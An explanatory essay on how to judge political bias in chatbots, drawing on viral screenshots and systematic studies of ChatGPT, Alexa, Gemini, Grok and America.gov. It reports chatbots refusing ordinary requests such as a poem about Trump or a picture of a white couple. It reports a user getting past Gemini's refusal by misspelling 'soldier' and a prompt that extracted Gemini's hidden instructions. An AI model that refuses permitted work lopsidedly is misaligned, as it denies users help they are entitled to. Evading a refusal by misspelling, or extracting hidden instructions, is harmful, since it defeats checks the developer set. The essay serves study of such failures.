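# Viral screenshots and systematic studies as evidence of political bias in chatbots

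## What people mean when they call a chatbot politically biased

In the everyday sense, a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Elon Musk's Grok is politically biased when what it writes favours one political side. Conservatives complained of left-wing bias within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Democrats have since said they fear bias towards the right. People support these claims with viral screenshots of single exchanges or with systematic studies of many responses.

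In early 2023 a Twitter user reported that ChatGPT had declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but then wrote one about Joe Biden. The tweet drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. In October 2026 a Swedish research team announced the results of a far larger test, in which six language models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Only Grok stood out, with marked deviations on migration, crime and gender, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The results were published in a university press release, which presumably reached fewer people than the tweet.

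The tweet and the study concern different faults, though people call both of them bias. The Swedish team classified texts by their stance on policy issues, a method that would probably miss a refusal to praise one particular politician. The study's larger scale is therefore not enough to dismiss the tweet.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every chatbot runs on a model, a program that takes in text, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and then refine it using scores that human raters give to its answers. Either stage can introduce political bias. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the raters may matter more than the text, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that rater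 bias is the kind that worries him most.

The chatbot is the product that a company builds around the model. It includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the company can rewrite without retraining the model. Some of these instructions are political. Anthropic uses them to apply neutrality rules to every conversation on Claude.ai. Others only fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The software developer Simon Willison found that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Trump was the current president, because the model's training data was too old and it would otherwise have denied this. Without that line, a user could have captured a screenshot of a denial that looked partisan but came from outdated training data.

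Companies also add filters that screen requests or replies, and memory that brings in material from the user's earlier conversations. They add a search tool that fetches web pages for the model to draw on, so a lopsided choice of pages can skew the answer. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) relays roughly this complaint from two news researchers writing in Politico magazine. Outsiders can see only part of these additions. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes Claude's core prompt but leaves out the blocks that govern memory, web search and other tools.

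Memory can change an individual political answer considerably. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. When one Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for with memory off, graders scored the answer as perfectly balanced; with memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. The average effect across participants was small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

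Most researchers test the model through the API, the programmers' route to it, rather than through the chatbot. The API is easier to automate and usually bypasses the product's own system prompt and memory. Anthropic's *System prompts*, for instance, states that the company's prompt updates do not apply to the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes by holding long conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies and delusions, through the website and through the API. With the older GPT-4o, flattery, escalation and similar faults were nearly twice as intense through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the faults were more intense through the website. The same API model also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. The study did not concern politics, but it is a good reason not to read an API result as a direct description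 of what chatbot users see.

The program also usually draws each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. The Brookings researchers asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT whether prosecutors should prosecute people arrested for low-level offences such as shoplifting. It sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support". Only programmers using the API can turn off most of this randomness, and anyone who wants a particular answer can keep asking the question.

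A fault in any of these layers can look the same on the screen, yet the layers carry very different implications about the company. X, Musk's social network, has a feature called "Explain this post" in which Grok supplies background to other people's posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, rebuilt it from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's background claims backed the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones. The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The tilt depended on a single guideline, which called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives"; without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Here someone at the company wrote the cause down, and someone could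 delete it. (Whether the writer foresaw the effect on abortion posts is another matter.)

In the case of the Trump poem, Semafor's sources at OpenAI said that the company had never made a rule about Trump or trained the model to avoid him. The article suggests that the model may have refused because raters had marked down incendiary text, a lot of incendiary text surrounds Trump, and the model generalised too far. If so, the refusal was lopsided even though nobody had ordered it.

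### Four complaints under one word

Immigration is a convenient issue for separating the things that "biased" can mean.

The complaint may be about the model's lean, the political direction of its answers when someone asks it for opinions. In April 2023 the Brookings researchers told ChatGPT to respond to a series of statements with only "Support" or "Not support". It answered "Support" to "Undocumented immigrants benefit American society" and "Not support" to the opposite statement, and it gave the same answers on three attempts. Those answers lean left on this item. But the format has weaknesses. ChatGPT also answered "Not support" both when told that a universal basic income would be good policy and when told that it would be bad policy, so someone who tried only one of these statements would have formed a firm but mistaken idea of its position.

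A chatbot can avoid stating opinions and still produce slant, which is one-sidedness in what a written answer stresses, what it omits or how it words things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a test question about the role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. An answer with four paragraphs on migrant deaths and one sentence on security would be slanted even if every statement in it were true, and so would an answer with the proportions reversed.

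Unequal treatment can be seen only by comparing two replies, such as a persuasive essay for admitting more immigrants and one for admitting fewer. Researchers call requests that are identical except for their political side paired prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other only in bullet points. Refusing to do a task can also be a form of unequal treatment. A chatbot that refuses to write either immigration essay is unhelpful but consistent, whereas one that refuses only the restrictionist essay favours one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches in tone and engagement on immigration, gun control and affirmative action. The paper treats this inconsistency as bias, rather than strong opinions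 in themselves. For example, a person who says "I hate cats" shows no bias against cats if he dislikes all animals equally.

People may also mean that a chatbot produced a single outrageous output. If a chatbot called migrants vermin even once, a thousand courteous replies on border policy would not excuse it. Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and Grok's praise of Hitler became famous as failures of this type.

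A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, as GPT-5.5 did. Phan and colleagues scored it at 90% on Anthropic's paired-prompt test of whether a model helps both sides equally, but at 38% on their own measure of whether its rhetoric stays the same across a pair. In a test for The Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) found that 80% of the answers from ChatGPT's model contained only left-leaning arguments. That model was GPT-5.5, according to AInauten's piece of the same title. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on the two measures Phan and colleagues used, at 91% and about 41%, but in the Post's test it presented both sides more than 90% of the time. The Post used the API and capped answers at 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the result. Still, a reader who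 saw only one of these figures would misjudge how the two models compare.

A chatbot's lean on a political questionnaire is a poor guide to its other political behaviour. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found the usual pattern, with most agreement with the left-wing parties and least with the right. It then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and told them to vote. Their votes best matched the recommendations of the centre and centre-right parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. The size of this shift is uncertain, because the comparison rests on only eight models and the questionnaire allowed four possible answers while the referenda allowed only yes or no, but its direction is harder to dismiss. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals,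 both progressive and conservative, which is hardly a left-right bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found something similar when they had models polish people's social media posts. The edits shifted the opinions in the posts even though the models were instructed to preserve the meaning. The opinions the models stated outright correlated only moderately with the direction of the shift (r = .41, where 1 would be a perfect match). On atheism, the models' stated opinions and their edits went in opposite directions.

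### No agreed neutral point

All four complaints assume some idea of what an unbiased chatbot would do, but there is no accepted one. Anthropic concedes that political bias has "no agreed-upon definition", and its test differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic scores equal helpfulness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. A model could therefore improve on one company's test without improving on the other's.

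*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that no institution could satisfy all three together. For a chatbot, they would mean following the same rules for everyone, intending no side's advantage, and leaving no side better off. Identical rules can easily help one side more. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add that the political centre is itself a position and that silence tends to favour whoever is already stronger. But they consider neutrality a matter of degree, which developers can approximate by declining a question, setting out all the reasonable views, or labelling a one-sided answer as such. Each method has drawbacks. In the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its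 resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Readers will disagree about whether that shows admirable balance or a failure of judgement, and no measurement can settle the question.

### Did it happen, how often, and why

Three questions apply to any evidence of political bias, whoever produces it. The first is whether it happened, including whether the reply is genuine and complete and what the user typed beforehand. The second is how often it happens. The third is why it happens, meaning which layer caused it and whether anyone intended it. A screenshot can at most help answer the first question, and large studies are mainly useful for the second. Answering the third usually takes an experiment like the one on X's guidelines, or records that only the company holds.

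The base rate of a behaviour is the share of replies that show it, and it depends heavily on which replies one counts. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies a day, a million of them about politics, and 1% of those political replies are slanted. The company could report that 0.001% of all replies are slanted and a critic could report that 1% of political replies are, and both would be correct. Anyone looking for slanted replies to screenshot would have 10,000 new ones every day.

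OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If only one reply in 1,000 were political, an overall rate just under 0.01% could mean bias in almost one political reply in ten. The Princeton team counted only answers to requests for voting advice, and its graders found that two of 576 endorsed a candidate outright. A screenshot of either answer would have been authentic but unrepresentative of the other 574.

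Small samples also mislead in the opposite direction, by missing rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would have had only about a 14% chance of appearing in the 148,000 Swedish texts. In a billion replies it would appear about a thousand times, and any user who saw it could make it public by posting a screenshot.

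## Paired screenshots in which a chatbot refuses one politician

The February 2023 tweet about Trump and Biden showed two exchanges. When the user typed "write a poem about the positive attributes of Trump", ChatGPT replied that it was not programmed to produce partisan or political content. When asked for the same poem about Biden, it wrote verses about "a leader with a heart so true", as USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) recorded. Elon Musk, then Twitter's owner, called the result a serious concern. Altman tweeted the same day that OpenAI was working on more neutral default settings, which would take some time.

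OpenAI's researchers had been noticing such replies since ChatGPT's release, according to Semafor, and called them "refusals", meaning that the chatbot had declined requests it should have answered. Conservative critics suspected that the refusals were deliberate. One of them, the commentator Alexander Zubatov, told Semafor that some of ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that someone seemed to be biasing its answers. Two weeks after the tweet, OpenAI conceded in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that many complaints about bias were valid and that ChatGPT sometimes refused things it shouldn't. It described any political biases that emerged from its training as "bugs, not features".

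Others who tried the test had mixed results. Benzinga, a financial news site, got a poem about Trump. The Brookings researchers used a plainer request in mid-April, "Write a poem about" followed by the president's name, and ChatGPT still refused to write about Trump but wrote about Biden. When they tried again in early May, it wrote the Trump poem too.

The refusal turned up again ten weeks later under a different wording, so it was probably more than a single chance result. Benzinga's poem suggests that ChatGPT did not always refuse. Trying the request fifty times with each name would have taken an afternoon and shown how lopsided ChatGPT was. It is unclear why the refusal disappeared. The reason may be the clearer instructions about "controversial figures and themes" that OpenAI had promised its reviewers in February.

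### How a refusal can arise without a rule

OpenAI said its training process was more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. Human reviewers rated the model's answers using guidelines, some as broad as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and the model had to generalise from those ratings to requests no reviewer had seen.

The over-generalisation that Semafor suggested would work through statistical resemblance. A request to praise Trump contains nothing offensive, but it would look slightly riskier to the model than the same request about Biden if Trump's name had appeared beside abuse more often. Refusals are also close to all or nothing, because a model that has begun to apologise usually goes on to refuse. A small difference in how risky two requests look can therefore produce a full poem about one politician and a flat refusal for the other.

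This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on the 2023 model. OpenAI's denial, which came through Semafor's sources, ruled out any rule about Trump but not a general policy of steering away from politics. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that ChatGPT was trained to steer away from politics. Such a policy can affect two politicians differently without naming either.

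The same caution can also help the politician concerned. In October 2025, *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Google's search engine offered no AI summary for "does trump show signs of dementia", although it did for similar searches about Biden and Barack Obama. *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches* (Lubin) reported the same difference between Trump and Biden for "is trump in cognitive decline". The chatbot had refused to praise Trump in 2023, whereas Google withheld criticism of him. Both results could come from excessive caution about a contested name, or from two companies having different motives, with one anxious not to offend a sitting president.

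Some observations would favour a deliberate rule over a learned refusal. A filter that looks for a name blocks a harmless request containing "Trump" and lets through a hostile one about "the 45th president", whereas a learned refusal should become gradually less likely as requests become milder. A refusal that appears or vanishes within hours probably comes from the product around the model, since retraining takes much longer. The same is probably true of a refusal that occurs on the website but not through the API. The best evidence is the text of the rule in a leaked document or a published system prompt.

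The stock phrasing that made Zubatov suspicious is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers can teach a model to repeat a polite phrase by rewarding it.

### Alexa and the missing override

On September 3, 2024, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "Why should I vote for Donald Trump?" Alexa answered that it could not provide content promoting a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". The video drew millions of views. A Trump spokesman accused Amazon of election interference, and Senator Graham (2024) wrote to Amazon's chief executive the next day that for many conservatives the exchange was "exhibit A" of a liberal bias among technology companies.

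The behaviour was easy to reproduce. For Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*, reporters asked about each candidate several times on several devices. On the Echo Dot and the Echo Pop, Alexa refused to answer about Trump and praised Harris. The Echo Show, a model with a screen, gave useless answers to both questions, dating the coming election to November 2020 when asked about Trump and bringing up Alaska when asked about Harris. On September 6, the fact-checking team VERIFY tested several devices and found that Alexa now refused both questions, according to its report carried by the television station KGW.

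Amazon called the replies "an error that was quickly fixed". According to internal documents cited in the Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), the error came from a language-model component called Info LLM. Amazon had added it in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate, and at first it did reduce errors on political questions. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, which relied on an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff, adds that Amazon employees had written manual overrides for questions about voting for Trump or Biden, but not for Harris. These overrides are fixed replies that replace whatever Alexa would otherwise say. Between July 21, when Harris entered the race, and September 2, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris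 225 times.

So Amazon did have a deliberate rule, which named both Trump and Biden. If the woman in the video had also asked about Biden, Alexa should have refused him too, and viewers would have had reason to suspect that Harris was missing from a list. From the two answers alone, they could not tell whether Amazon favoured Harris or had forgotten to include her. The complaint was still justified, because Alexa was making the case for one candidate and not the other two months before an election, and Amazon apologised for it at the briefing.

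The video reached many more people than the behaviour it recorded. Users had been asking Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris only about five times a day. Amazon noticed the problem within an hour of the video's posting and had an override in place within two hours, according to the same source. An employee also flagged a post, with nearly 3 million views, in which Alexa listed reasons *not* to vote for Trump, and workers had to block that answer separately. The Trump campaign's spokesman said that Amazon would never have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media, which may well be true given how rarely users asked the question.

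Alexa's wording is also relevant to Zubatov's suspicion. Amazon's override was a fixed sentence, yet Fox's reporters heard three differently worded refusals about Trump, so varied wording does not prove that a rule is absent.

### Google's AI Mode and the 2020 election

There is less evidence about the cause in a case from October 2026. Daniel Pearson, an editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer, asked AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, "who won the 2016 us presidential election", and it named Trump. When he asked "who won the 2020 us presidential election", it named nobody and referred him to the Federal Election Commission's official results (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Pearson wondered on X whether Google's AI was trying to win a Republican primary, so the suspected bias this time was towards the right.

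Journalists reproduced the refusal but found that it depended on the Google product and the user's apparent location. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that the separate Gemini app did name Biden. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests by other outlets that used VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. Ars Technica got direct answers from AI Mode when it connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A Fast Company writer in Britain got Biden's name until she switched her VPN to the United States. A model that had learned to avoid the 2020 election would probably avoid it in France as well, so these tests suggest that the refusal comes from a layer Google applies to American users.

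Google's explanation fits that. According to *Google's AI Chatbot Finally Gets its Facts Straight About Presidential Elections* (Boniello, 2026), the company said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. The 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races had fallen into a "technical gap" between the two. Google added that the fault affected both parties.

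The first screenshots offer some support for Google's explanation. Minutes before posting the 2020 refusal late on October 27, the same Bluesky user posted a screenshot in which Google's AI refused a question about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, was up for re-election. Murkowski last ran in 2022. Google gave its explanation after both screenshots were public, so the match is less impressive than a prediction would have been. Google had also announced a general policy of pointing voters to official sources before the November midterms, in Richardson (2026), *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. In *AI and Elections*, researchers at the nonprofit States United had found that Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links in February, apparently more often for election questions than for others.

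By October 29, less than two days after the first screenshot, AI Mode was naming Biden. Boniello then asked it about every presidential election back to 1976. It deflected on 2008 and 2012, both won by Obama, but answered correctly when she repeated the questions. The deflections were unexpected because both elections should have counted as historical. That both were Democratic wins could be chance, since Democrats won six of the thirteen elections and two picked at random would both be Democratic wins about 19% of the time. The change in answers on a second attempt also suggests chance. Google's explanation is the most likely one available, although, as Molloy points out, nobody outside the company can check it.

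### America.gov's changing answers

There is no official explanation to check for the US government's own chatbot, America.gov, which Trump launched on September 29, 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built it, the General Services Administration runs it, and Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok power it. Within hours it contradicted the president, telling Associated Press reporters who asked about the 2020 election that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. Democrats circulated the answers, and Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot in which the chatbot named Biden as the winner.

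America.gov's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the chatbot then declined "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies. This compares the same product's answers to similar questions at different times, which is a reasonable design because it removes the differences between politicians. But it works only if the answers before and after are each stable, and on America.gov they were not.

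At about 9:15 the next morning, Avery Lotz of Axios asked the chatbot who won in 2020, and it said it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, while another in Arkansas got Biden's name. In Florida, the chatbot responded differently to "Who won the 2020 election?" than to a question about what federal sources say about who won. By the time Lotz (2026) published *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that afternoon, she was getting the first day's answers again.

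Reports on inflation also diverge. On Tuesday, the chatbot corrected Trump's claim that he inherited the worst inflation in history when CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, asked about it. On Wednesday it would not answer, and Dale concluded that the administration appeared to have changed it so that it no longer debunked Trump. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reported his findings, but its headline stated the change as fact. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP asked the chatbot that same Wednesday whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever. It said no and cited official statistics, so either journalist's screenshot alone would have given a misleading picture of its answers that day.

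David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The questions may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it refuses could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may handle them differently. The site also reuses some answers for up to two hours, so one user's refusal could be shown to others. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be responsible but said the guardrails could also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

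A new instruction or filter still seems the most likely cause of the first refusals, which covered several subjects at once and began within hours of launch, far too soon for retraining. Chance and stored answers would then explain Wednesday's inconsistent responses. It is harder to say whether anyone wrote the instruction to protect Trump. A ban on all political commentary would also stop the chatbot from contradicting the president, and a cautious official might order one for that reason or simply to keep a benefits website out of the news. It would have helped to ask who won in 2016 during the same hour. If the chatbot had answered that question but refused the one about 2020, the innocent explanation would be much harder to defend.

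### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent legal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' responses to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office accused all four companies' chatbots of misleading answers, but it named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having put Trump last. It did not say where Microsoft's Copilot had placed him.

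A reporter for the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) put the question to ChatGPT. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock", and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Bailey's case for Trump rested instead on the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. ChatGPT's list is mostly about how Trump has spoken to and about American Jews, while Bailey's is mostly about Israel, so a ranking depends on which of these is being judged. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, makes the broader point that no "best president" question has an objective answer.

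Bailey's evidence also lacked a comparison. Someone has to come last in any ranking, and Trump's position on one list does not show whether the chatbots treat him differently from other presidents with similar records. A better test would have included a second ranking, on support for Israel, which Bailey's facts directly address. If a chatbot had put Trump last there too, that would have been stronger evidence of bias.

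His letters demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking particular inputs. Any proof of a deliberate rule would be in those records, but Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that the demand could cover nearly everything about how the companies train their models. Three of the four companies, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, gave Platformer no comment and have offered no public explanation. Two legal scholars told Platformer that the First Amendment protects the companies from this kind of pressure.

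### Why one pair is a weak experiment

In July 2024, Musk posted a picture of Google's search box suggesting "President Donald Duck" for "President Donald", and asked whether Google was interfering in the election. He included no comparison with other politicians. Fortune (2024) could not reproduce the result. It got no suggestions for "President Donald" or "President Trump", and also none for "President Joe" or "President Biden".

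By comparison, the poem tweet was good work. It showed the same kind of request for both men, which ruled out the possibility that ChatGPT refused to praise any politician. In a controlled experiment, researchers likewise change one thing, keep the rest the same, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. They often test employers for discrimination this way, by sending matched job applications under different names.

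Swapping one politician's name for another changes more than the party. In February 2023 Trump was a former president and Biden the sitting one. Harris had been a candidate for six weeks when the Alexa video appeared, too short a time to get onto Amazon's list. The Brookings researchers tried another pair, "Is President Biden a good president?" and "Was President Trump a good president?" Both answers began with a statement of neutrality, but only the one about Biden went on to list "notable accomplishments". Those questions also differ in tense, because only Biden was in office. Testing more politicians from each party would separate the effect of party from other differences between individuals.

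The other weakness of paired screenshots is that the two responses may differ by chance, a problem that only repetition can fix. A chatbot that refused half of all such requests at random, regardless of the name, would treat the two names differently in half of all pairs. A tweet can show just one pair, but Fox's reporters sensibly asked Alexa several times on several devices, and researchers who use paired prompts test hundreds or thousands of pairs.

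## Google Gemini's historical images, February 2024

The Gemini screenshots of February 2024 were in one respect better evidence than a pair of poems, because each showed an error without needing a comparison. Anyone could check a picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform against history. Google admitted the error within days, but people still disagree about whether it reflected Google's politics.

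### Three weeks from launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024, a few days before renaming it from Bard to Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Complaints about the images spread widely in the week of February 19. A former Google employee posted images from requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", which showed mostly or only women of colour, and wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. A popular X account, @EndWokeness, posted Gemini's pictures for "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope". The magazine Reason found no white faces in these pictures, and at least one of the popes was a woman.

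On Wednesday, February 21, Google said that Gemini was "missing the mark" on some historical pictures. Musk, whose Grok competes with Gemini, called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday, and on Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation. The following Tuesday the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, put the sell-off in shares of Google's parent company at $90 billion.

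Pichai had promised a relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users writing in English. Gemini still would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals.

### What reporters got when they tried it

The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the viral images, according to its article *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. The user who posted the images of German soldiers said that Gemini had refused his first request and complied only when he asked for "a 1943 German Solidier", according to The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. The misspelling presumably got past a filter on Nazi-era requests, but that does not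 explain why the soldiers were people of colour, which he had not asked for.

Reporters who ran their own tests got mixed results. Robertson asked Gemini for the Founding Fathers on February 21 and got groups of almost exclusively white men, according to her Verge article, *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. Her request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman did not serve in the Senate until 1922. The desktop version refused to draw German soldiers of the Nazi period, while a colleague's mobile app drew a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Engadget's reporters, however, got people of colour when they asked for the Founding Fathers or for popes, according to its follow-up, *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected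 for diversity*. When they asked Gemini to make the popes historically accurate, it refused to draw any.

Some of this variation may be due to chance. The product may also have been changing while reporters tested it, since Google had said on February 21 that it was working on an immediate fix. Nobody counted how often the errors occurred, and the pause made it impossible to do so later. Still, reporters at two outlets got the same kind of error with their own prompts, which shows that the screenshots were not faked or one-off accidents.

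Engadget also reported that the request "Generate a glamour shot of a ... couple" worked when users filled the gap with "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African", but not when they asked for a white couple. These paired prompts reveal unequal treatment, which the female pope, a factual mistake, does not. Gemini's angriest critics had accused it of refusing to draw one group while drawing others.

### How a hidden instruction can produce such pictures

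Google explained the two problems separately in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". It also said the model had become much more cautious over time than intended and refused harmless requests because it mistakenly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of something Gemini should have drawn.

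He did not explain what the tuning consisted of. Most outside accounts say that Gemini rewrote people's requests before passing them to a separate image model called Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared Gemini's role to that of a middle manager. If a user typed "a German soldier from 1943", Gemini's language model would receive those words along with a standing instruction, hidden from the user, to vary the ethnicity and gender of people in pictures. It would then write new descriptions, one of which might be "a South Asian woman as a German soldier, 1943", and Imagen 2 would draw them. The user would see the picture beneath his own words, not the rewritten ones.

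The same instruction works well for a picture of someone walking a dog, but it fails for the soldier unless someone has written an exception for history or the language model supplies one. Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quotes a user who complained that asking for more historically accurate founders made the pictures less accurate. The instruction could also explain this, because it would have applied to the second request as much as to the first.

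Decent evidence supports this account. OpenAI had used the technique since July 2022, when it began secretly inserting words such as "Black", "female" and "Asian" into requests to its image generator DALL-E 2, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes a post by Peter Gostev, an AI expert, from about two weeks before the pause. Gostev published a prompt that got Gemini to disclose its image instructions, and observed that Gemini added different groups to users' requests. Chatbots sometimes invent such instructions when users ask for them, but Gostev posted before there was a scandal to explain. Robertson's images of senators also fit the account, because Gemini introduced them as "diverse", a word she had not typed.

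Google's post confirmed the aim and the failure but did not confirm that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* rightly warned that outsiders did not know this for certain. Raghavan's word "tuned" could equally describe a change made through training. The refusals to draw white couples probably had a different cause, more like the over-generalised caution that may have stopped ChatGPT from praising Trump.

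### The stereotypes that the tuning was meant to correct

Image models learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures. When a request leaves a detail unspecified, they tend to fill it in with whatever was most typical in those pictures. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced images of only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced only people who looked non-white. Retraining a model on a more balanced collection is expensive, while adding a sentence to its instructions costs almost nothing.

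In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four bland prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, repeating each one 400 times per model. More than 96% of the 3,200 pictures showed people whom his software classified as white. Google's model produced more women than men, and OpenAI's did the opposite. In February 2024 users had complained that they could not get Gemini to draw white people, and two years later a Google model drew almost nobody else. The comparison is loose, because Balestri used the API and the 2024 fault was in the chatbot, but it suggests that without some correction the pictures will skew towards white people.

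### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, directly measured how much requests for diversity reduce historical accuracy. They compiled 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part, and used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to label which races or genders the group had included. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 then drew each group, first from a plain request and then from one that also called for racial or gender diversity, and software classified the faces. An image model receives the same text whether a user or a company adds the extra words, so this is a fair imitation of a hidden instruction. Gemini itself was unavailable because of the pause.

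With the added wording, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% on which races were present, and from 77.4% to about 72% on which race was dominant. Stable Diffusion's scores fell less. For just over half of the racial entries, the pictures became more diverse, and for nearly two-thirds of those entries, they also became less accurate.

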